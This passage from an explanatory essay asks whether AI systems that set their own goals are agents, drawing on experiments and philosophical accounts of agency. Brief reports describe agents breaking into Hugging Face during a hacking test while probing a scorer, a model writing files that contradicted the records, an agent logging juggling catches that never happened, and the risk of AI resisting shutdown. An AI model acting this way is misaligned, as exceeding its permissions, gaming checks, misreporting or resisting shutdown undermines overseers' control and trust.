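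The models differed widely. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything under the open instructions, while Apertus-8B did so in 90 per cent of runs, although most of its files were generic filler. Kozachek and Srivastava also asked the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, which barely changed the behaviour of most models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested only under this instruction, worked on one of the waiting problems in 87 per cent of its runs. In 35 per cent of its runs, it wrote a file that contradicted the records. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) also reports that agents told to "do what you want" develop habits that differ between models but are stable over repeated runs.

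The models also differed on the island. Five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did a much narrower range of things than the Claude agents, even though they were given the same description of Eko as curious. Only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files than acting on the island.

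An agent can also take up aims that nobody gave it while it is doing an assigned task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Nobody had given them that aim, but it appears to have served their assigned task.

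### Why the two main studies seem to clash

The potion game and the island encourage different habits. Once a player knows one recipe, brewing the same potion fills the flask every time, and the menu contains only what the designers put there. A model that treats a full flask as success therefore has a good reason to keep brewing that potion. The island has no such signal of success. An agent that has climbed the Spire gets nothing for climbing it again, and it can combine a few objects into a very large number of projects.

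The studies also measure variety differently. Molinaro and colleagues measure how evenly a player's choices spread over six potions, whereas the account of the island counts every new figure and game. If we counted "draw something with the cubes" as a single goal, agent 12 would look about as repetitive as GPT-5 did with the potion it chose most often.

Memory probably contributes too. The models in the potion game could see all their earlier turns, but nobody asked them to draw lessons from those turns. The island agents had to write notes, and each new session began with those notes. An agent that reads a list of what it has already done can see that another butterfly would be a repeat. Similarly, Nachkov and colleagues' small model often proposed the same task again because it had not recorded doing it. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to store each task with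 its actions and their outcome.

The length of the run also matters. Thirty hours gives an agent time to fail at something, do something else and come back, as agent 1 did with the Spire. But extra time would not have helped GPT-5 much in the potion game, because it already had enough turns to find every recipe and used most of those turns on one potion.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The main island runs used Claude Opus 4.7, which was not in the potion study, and OpenAI's models behaved rather narrowly in both studies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both. In the potion study, it fixed on the first item in the list and rarely succeeded. On the island, where thirteen agents used it for ten hours each, it made up its own rules and challenges and returned to old activities in new forms, though less than Opus 4.7 did. Since the same model behaved so differently in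 the two studies, the setting must matter a good deal.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show which part of the setting made the difference. Cloos and colleagues varied the model and the description of Eko's character, but kept the notes and the automatic messages in every run. Molinaro and colleagues varied the wording, the reasoning and how much of the history the model could see, but never gave the models notes of their own or more than 144 free choices. Giving Sonnet 4.5 the potion game with a notebook, an hourly reset and thirty hours to play would help separate these explanations.

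## Whether setting such goals makes a system an agent

An agent acts, whereas a grain of sand carried along by a current only has something happen to it. The larva of a sponge swims towards light, dodges threats and settles on a suitable part of a reef. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper, updated July 2026) counts the larva as an agent with few abilities. The larva has only the beginnings of a nervous system and cannot plan, so it does not pick something it keeps failing at and train for it. If the paper is right, a system can be an agent without being able to set itself goals beyond its competence.

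The capacity to set such goals might still be enough to make a system an agent. Agent 9 would then qualify, because it set out to climb the Spire before it knew how. That depends on what agency requires, and philosophers disagree widely about this. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that they have mostly started from human intentional action, which makes simpler kinds of agency hard to explain. Others start from bacteria or learning machines and require much less for agency.

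### Accounts that include simple organisms

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that a thing has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by assuming that it has them. Almost nobody could predict a chess program's next move by reading its code, but if we assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, we can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance.

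Dung argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that attributing goals to a table or a pocket calculator does not help us predict or explain anything. He is answering the objection that everything would count as an agent, since we could "predict" that a table will stay where it is because it wants to. Attributing goals to a bacterium does help, because it avoids harmful substances in many different situations.

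Any system that organises its efforts around a goal is easier to predict once we know the goal. Someone who knew that agent 9 wanted to reach the Spire could have guessed that it would fetch a cube after its jump from the rock fell short. The capacity to set such goals is therefore sufficient for agency on Dennett's account, though a much simpler capacity would also be enough. The account still excludes some cases, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's play in the potion game. The model kept repeating recipes that had already failed, so we would have predicted its play badly by assuming that it wanted a full flask.

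Most philosophers of action look instead at what causes behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard theory holds that an agent's mental states and events cause her intentional actions. Donald Davidson gave the best-known version in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Suppose a woman opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes that opening it will let some in. Her desire and belief give her a reason to open the window and also cause her to do it.

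An action is intentional only if the agent's desire and belief cause it in the right way. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson imagines a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief cause his hand to open, but he does not let go intentionally.

A similar doubt applies to language models that write down their reasons, because the text might accompany the behaviour without causing it. The experiments with deleted notes reduce this doubt a little. When the researchers removed a technique from agent 2's notes, the agent built far fewer towers. The notes therefore caused some of its behaviour, and their effect fitted their content, as a belief's would.

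The belief-desire account does not require difficult goals, since even something as easy as opening a window can be an action. Whether simple organisms qualify as agents depends on what counts as a belief. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, which excludes mice as well as bacteria, but many philosophers who accept his account of action reject this restriction.

A third account starts from living things. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for what others have called minimal agency. An agent must be an individual, which means that its own processes mark it off from its surroundings, as a cell does by building its membrane. Its relation to those surroundings must be asymmetrical, so that it is a source of activity and is not merely acted on. And it must regulate this activity by norms of its own. A bacterium that swims towards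 sugar meets all three conditions. If it swims the wrong way, it may starve, so in a sense that is a mistake for the bacterium itself and not only for an observer.

Barandiaran and his co-authors conclude that an agent regulates its interactions with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. They find clear examples even among very simple models of early cells and do not restrict the definition to living things. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) uses the same idea in a longer account, from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

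On this account, setting oneself a hard goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an agent. Agent 9 climbed the Spire, but the climb did not help keep it running. People supplied its computer, electricity and files, and would have done so even if it had stayed on the beach for thirty hours.

### Learning what leads to what

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) describes what he calls the instrumental view, on which a system is an agent if it has learned to respond selectively to its inputs, through a process that is sensitive to how its outputs affect what happens next. Such a system can learn to do something unrewarding now because doing so makes a better result possible later.

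One common method, Q-learning, shows how this works. The learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action, it calculates an error,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and moves its estimate some way towards removing that error. R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state. Suppose a robot arm can nudge a cube, which is worth 1 point in total, or lift it, which earns nothing itself but makes it possible to stack the cube for 10 points. With γ = 0.9 and an initial estimate of 0 for lifting, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If the arm raises its estimate by a third of that, lifting is now worth 3, and the arm will prefer it to nudging.

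An image classifier such as AlexNet also learns, but its label for one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. Butlin doesn't count it as an agent because it cannot learn to choose labels for their effect on later inputs. He also excludes programs that plan with a model supplied entirely by their programmers, because they have not learned anything.

AlphaZero seems to meet Butlin's conditions, although its designers chose its only goal. So a system can be an agent on the instrumental view without choosing its goals. Choosing a goal may not count as an action. Butlin excludes most systems that solve "bandit" problems, in which a player looks for the slot machine that pays best and playing one machine does not change the situation. A simple rule that selects goals by learning progress is similar, because it does not account for how practising one goal will open up others. The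 arm could therefore be acting when it lifts, even if it was not acting when it selected lifting as a goal.

Butlin and Dennett can also disagree about two systems that behave identically. Suppose engineers train one program by reinforcement learning and then train another to copy it. Dennett would treat the two alike, but Butlin says only the original is an agent, because the copy's training never depended on the results of its own actions. This matters for language models, which first learn to predict the next word in human-written text. Butlin does not think this training makes them agents. Further reinforcement learning, now widely used, could supply what is missing, because the model's earlier steps then affect later ones and the result determines the reward.

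The instrumental view has some difficulty with goals that a system has never reached. Butlin suggests that goals, like the functions of organs, come from a history of selection or learning. The heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive and reproduce. But agent 9 had never received a reward for standing on the Spire. If its history gave it that goal, the history must have done so indirectly, for instance by rewarding the agent for solving many other problems. Butlin's view can allow for this, but it is then harder to say which goals the history supports.

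In the later article *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that learners which use a model to search ahead may even act for reasons. Dung thinks this standard is too low. On his account, acting for a reason may require the ability to recognise it as a reason, reflect on it, and accept or reject it, in which case working out that a chess move wins the queen would not be enough.

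*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead defines an agent, whether natural or artificial, by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. AlphaZero does something like this when it simulates possible continuations of a game. This definition, too, depends on how a system compares actions, so a system can be an agent even if somebody else chose its goal.

### Keeping a plan

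The more demanding accounts describe abilities that people have and bacteria lack. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman describes people as planning agents. Suppose a man decides on Monday to go to the cinema on Friday. He has to work out how to get there, he turns down a dinner invitation for Friday evening, and he does not reconsider every time he passes a restaurant. He could change his mind, but he needs a reason to. Such an intention differs from a strong desire, which might lead him to the cinema without organising the rest of his week.

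Plans are usually incomplete. The man can settle on the film before he knows which bus to take, and Bratman thinks this is sensible because people have limited time and cannot foresee everything. The incompleteness of plans also explains how someone can take up a goal without having the means to attain it. The child settles on the handstand and leaves most of the details for later.

A planning agent must keep its goal and look for means to attain it, so choosing a hard goal is not enough. The robot with the joysticks often aimed at things it could not do, but it dropped each attempt after five seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept trying to brew a single potion through more than a hundred failures, without working out how. Some island agents both kept a goal and looked for means for several hours. Agent 1 repeatedly returned to the Spire with new methods, although it may have chosen the Spire anew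 in each session.

The capacity to set such goals isn't necessary for planning either, since a man who only plans easy trips to the cinema is still a planning agent. Bratman's account also allows that someone can try to do something without intending to do it, as in his example of the linked video games. So a system might organise its efforts around a hard goal and still lack the settled intention that planning requires.

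One could test a system's commitment by offering it something slightly more attractive halfway through a project. A planning agent should usually carry on, but it should stop if it learns that the project has become pointless.

### Wanting to have one's desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compares people addicted to the same drug. One hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants to stay clean, and he wants the second desire to prevail. If he gives in, he feels that something has overpowered him. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, takes the drug and has no view about which of his desires should prevail.

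Wantons can be clever and can work hard for what they want. A learner that always pursues whatever it has been improving at resembles a wanton. It may choose goals far beyond its present competence, but it has no attitude toward the way it chooses them. On Frankfurt's account, then, setting such goals is not enough to make something a person. It is not necessary either, because an addict who hates his addiction is a person even if he sets himself only easy goals.

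Frankfurt allows that wantons act. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he compares a spider that walks across the ground with a spider whose legs a boy moves by pulling strings. The legs may move in the same way, but only the first spider guides its movements. Higher-order desires distinguish persons from other agents, so a machine could fail Frankfurt's test for being a person and still be an agent.

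It is hard to tell whether a language model has such desires. An island agent could write that it likes being curious, but many people have written similar sentences, and the model could easily produce one without any effect on its behavior. It would be better evidence if the agent disapproved of one of its own tendencies and then managed to act differently. For example, it might notice that it always chases records, decide that this is dull, and stop choosing such goals.

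### Setting ends and questioning them

Kant comes closest to making the choice of goals essential to agency. In the part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* on virtue, he says that the capacity to set oneself ends of any kind distinguishes humanity from animality. This capacity is a mark of rational beings, not of everything that moves itself.

An end can be easy to attain. A person who decides to have a picnic sets herself an end, even if she has a basket ready and lives next to a park. But a being that could choose only among things it could already do would lack much of the capacity to set ends, since Kant allows for *any* end.

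Kant adds that others can force a person to act but cannot force her to have an end, because only she can adopt one. A father can make his daughter practise the piano for an hour, but he cannot make her adopt the aim of becoming a pianist. If this is right, engineers who build a target into a program do not thereby give it an end in Kant's sense. AlphaZero's training makes it play to win, but it never had the chance to adopt or reject winning as an aim.

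In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard explains this power through reflection. An animal that wants food normally goes and gets it, whereas a person can step back from her desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act. Suppose the child realises that she wants to do a handstand mainly to annoy her sister. She might decide this is a poor reason and drop the plan, or find another reason to continue.

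Korsgaard still counts other animals as agents. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she treats their instincts as the principles they act on, although the animals cannot question those principles. Her account supports a division like Frankfurt's, in which many creatures act but only some can assess what moves them. The corresponding ability in a machine would be to question its rule for selecting goals. PowerPlay looks for the easiest task it cannot yet do, but it cannot assess whether easy tasks are worth learning. A language model can write down that question and answer it, but it is difficult to show that the answer affects what the model does next.

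### Profiles instead of a single line

Because so many requirements for agency have been proposed, some recent authors no longer look for a single boundary between agents and everything else. Chai and Railton list seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the world, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing these things without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts when it detects dust has some of these capacities to a low degree. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is an agent, provided we keep its limits in mind.

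According to Chai and Railton, people still supply most of the end goals of AI systems, and the systems choose only plans and subgoals. A passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and the taxi works out the route. Animals and people also change their end goals, and Chai and Railton suggest that this helps them adapt, because behaviour fixed in advance takes less thought but suits only circumstances that recur. Choosing end goals would therefore give an AI system a fuller kind of agency, though it could be an agent without doing so.

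Dung's account has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (the ability to affect the world without help), planning, and acting for reasons. He holds that the other four all require some goal-directedness. Self-set goals belong mainly under autonomy. A system has a little autonomy if it can start doing things without a prompt, and a lot if it also learns and develops goals that its designer did not deliberately give it. A cat is highly autonomous because it acquires new preferences during its life.

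An island agent is difficult to compare with a cat. The agent can write a ten-step plan and find new projects, but it waits for an automatic message whenever it stops, and it affects only a simulated world. The cat acts without such messages and catches real mice. On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Neither meets this condition, so neither has more agency overall.

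Dung also distinguishes pursuing an outcome from acting out of habit. Psychologists test this in animals by making a reward less attractive. For example, they can make a rat dislike the food it has learned to get by pressing a lever, then see whether it still presses. A rat that presses to get the food should stop, while one acting from habit may carry on. Nobody tried this with the hiders that had learned to build shelters. The same test would suit island agents. If the Spire sank into the sea, an agent that was collecting cubes only to climb it should stop collecting them.

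### Choosing a final goal

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, reserves "full autonomy" for a system that decides what its final goal will be. A system that only chooses its own means does not qualify. Engineers call a driverless car autonomous because nobody steers it, but it goes where its passenger tells it to. Totschnig argues that a fully autonomous system is possible in principle, but does not claim that anybody can build one now.

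He is arguing against a view he attributes to Bostrom and others. On that view, a rational agent judges every possible action by its final goal. Changing the goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent will never choose to change it. People change direction in life, on this view, because evolution left them with a muddle of competing desires and no truly final goal.

Totschnig replies that a system's understanding of its goal depends on its understanding of the world. Suppose a very powerful machine has the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. It could eventually use up all the paper and all the people who might clip it, so it has to judge whether a bent piece of wire is still a paper clip when there is nothing to clip. If it judges that it isn't, it will stop well before that point. More exact instructions would not completely remove the problem, because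 even technical terms depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. An engineer ordered to produce phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to decide what to do about the order.

This shows that a machine's behaviour could change greatly without anyone rewriting its goal, but it is less clear that the machine would have chosen a new one. If a gardener asks for bluebells and her assistant discovers that the plant she meant has another name, he has learned what his task was all along. Totschnig considers such reinterpretation a form of full autonomy for practical purposes, mainly because designers cannot predict where it will lead, but their inability to predict a change does not show that the machine chose it.

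Totschnig also argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, know that a goal needs some value to support it, and adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. But understanding a standard doesn't guarantee caring about it. A machine might understand that people find endless paper clips absurd and still go on making them. Totschnig's argument works only if a general intelligence would be moved by what it concludes about values, which his opponents deny.

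In a reply to Totschnig, Dennis (2020) interprets him as holding that a system's values would control how it changed its goals. We can then ask where those values came from and whether the system could change them too. Totschnig says that goals chosen under a fixed ordering of preferences are only subordinate goals. By that standard, a learner that follows a fixed selection rule isn't fully autonomous, even if its choices are surprising.

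### Who wrote the rule

People who build goal-setting systems also write the rules for selecting goals, or train the models that select them, so a critic can say that the goals belong to the designers. A washing machine measures its water to determine when to spin, but we do not credit it with deciding to spin. The argument that all such choices serve one fixed reward function seems to strengthen the objection, because it makes every self-set goal look like a means to something the designers wanted.

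The usual reply is that our own rules for choosing goals come from evolution and upbringing. The child did not choose to enjoy movement, to admire older girls, or to live on a street where girls do handstands. If a goal isn't someone's own when the rule she used to choose it came from outside her, then the handstand is not the child's goal. Almost everyone would reject that conclusion, so the critic needs a better reason than the rule's outside origin.

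This reply removes one argument against machines but does not show that their goals are their own. It would work just as well for the washing machine, whose rule also came from outside. Whether a goal is a system's own must therefore depend on how the system uses its rule, not on where the rule came from. Dung similarly assumes that an account of agency should be neutral about a system's origin.

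The critic can point out that designers have purposes while evolution has none, and that nobody wanted the child to take up handstands. Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) describes an imaginary case that tests how much this matters. A goddess wants a particular thing done in thirty years, and she knows enough about the world to put together a fertilised egg that will grow into a man who does it. Many people feel that he does not do it freely. Yet his thoughts and abilities may be exactly like those of a man who came about by chance in the same world, so it is hard to say what he lacks.

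Suppose an engineer types a rule that favours whatever a learner is improving at, and a corrupted file on another computer happens to produce the same rule. Both learners would choose, practise and give up in the same way. If both practised lifting a cube, it would be strange if that were the second learner's own goal and not the first's. The engineer's purpose matters for deciding who is responsible if something goes wrong, but it does not seem to settle whose goal it is.

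It does matter how specific the designer's purpose was. Some parents decide that their daughter will be a violinist, find her a teacher at three and keep her away from football. Others fill the house with instruments, balls and paint and see what happens. Both sets of parents influence their daughter, but if the second girl took up the violin, we would more readily say that she chose it. AlphaZero is closer to the first girl, because its designers wanted it to win and trained it for nothing else. The island agents are closer to the second. Their designers encouraged curiosity and put an inviting tower on the island, but they did not decide which agents would climb it or know about the cube-throwing rule that agent 1 discovered.

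Designers also keep a power that evolution and parents lack. An engineer can replace a model's weights overnight, whereas parents gradually lose control as a child grows up. This limits the system's independence, but a power that nobody uses doesn't necessarily change whose goal it is. If the child's parents could move her to a flat with no wall to practise handstands against but decide not to, the goal of doing a handstand is still hers.

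### Differences that could remain

A person can sometimes revise the rule by which she chooses. Someone who notices that she has always picked whatever would impress her mother may begin to choose differently. Even small children question some of what adults teach them. Chai and Railton cite research showing that, from the age of three or four, children resist requests they see as harmful or unfair. Upbringing differs from installing a program because the child takes part in it and can resist it.

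Nobody can revise all of their standards at once. The woman who stops trying to impress her mother relies on other standards, such as a wish to live honestly, which she did not invent from nothing. People also cannot decide to stop feeling hungry. The relevant ability is using some of one's standards to examine and change others, and it comes in degrees.

Most game and robot learners lack this ability, because their selection rules stay the same however much their skills improve. It is less clear whether language-model agents have it. An island agent cannot alter the model's weights, but its notes can change what it chooses in later sessions. Agent 10 cancelled its juggling record when it realised that its program had counted catches that never happened. This corrected a test of success, which is a smaller change than deciding that juggling records are not worth pursuing. Researchers could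 look for evidence of the larger change by giving an agent a good reason to distrust one of its tendencies, then checking whether it chooses differently for many sessions without further reminders. They would also need to give other agents a bad reason, because if those agents changed too, the agents might just be suggestible.

Another possible difference is that living things have a stake in their own survival. A bacterium that cannot find food falls apart, but nothing similar happens to AlphaZero when it loses. Somebody can stop the program, copy it and start it again next year. Chai and Railton mention the risk that an AI system may try to avoid being switched off, but such a system would be protecting itself to finish its task, whereas a bacterium's norms come from what it needs to exist.

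Engineers could make an agent earn its computing time and delete it if it failed. This would give it something to lose, though the engineers would still have chosen these conditions. In any case, a stake in survival does not seem to be what makes a particular goal one's own. A hunger striker may be ready to die for her cause, and few people would say this makes the cause less her own than a goal that keeps her alive, such as eating.

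The difference between how people and present systems choose goals more likely lies in the power to revise the rule they choose by than in having a stake in survival. A stake in survival may explain how the simplest creatures come to have norms at all, but it may not explain much about how a person makes a goal her own. Neither difference depends on how difficult a goal is. A person can question her reasons for choosing even an easy goal, which a system might never be able to do even if its rule led it to take on very hard problems.

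The table applies the accounts to AlphaZero, PowerPlay, the pair of roles in Absolute Zero, and the island agents. It shows whether each system meets each account's standard, which in the last four rows is higher than the standard for being an agent at all.

| Account | AlphaZero | PowerPlay | Proposer and solver | Island agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Yes: assuming that it wants to win predicts its moves | Weakly: knowing its search rule predicts more than giving it desires | Yes for the solver: assuming that it wants the right answer predicts when it stops | Yes: wanting to reach the Spire predicts fetching the rock and cubes |
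| Belief-desire account | Doubtful: its evaluations guide its moves but concern only the board | Doubtful: it tests changes and keeps those that work | Arguable: the written reasoning may or may not cause the answer | Plausible: deleting notes changed behaviour in fitting ways |
| Minimal agency | No: winning does nothing to sustain it | No: new skills do not keep it running | No: correct answers do not keep it running | No: people maintain it whatever it does |
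| Instrumental view | Yes: it learned moves for their effect on the result | In part: one network learned to steer a window, but another only labelled points | Yes: training rewards steps for the answer they lead to | Probably: developers use reinforcement learning to train such models |
| Dimensions of agency | Strong planning and learning, within one game | Adds tasks nobody specified, but hardly plans | Learns a great deal, within exercises that people set up | Plans and finds new goals, but needs prompts and acts in a simulation |
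| Planning agency | No: it reconsiders its plan at every move | No: it drops unfinished attempts when another task succeeds | No: neither role keeps a problem as an aim after the attempt | In part: some returned to the Spire for hours, but many projects were brief |
| Higher-order desires | No: it has no attitude to wanting to win | No: it cannot disapprove of favouring easy tasks | Not shown: writing about an aim does not show a wish to have it | Not shown: correcting a false record concerns results, not desires |
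| Setting and questioning ends | No: its designers set its end | No: it selects tasks but cannot ask whether they are worthwhile | Not shown: the proposer writes problems for a reward | In part: they chose ends nobody assigned, but whether they can question their reasons is unclear |
| Full autonomy | No: it cannot change what counts as winning | No: its rule for accepting tasks stayed fixed in the experiments | No: the researchers fixed the reward | Not shown: notes affect later choices, but replacing the selection rule would be a larger step |
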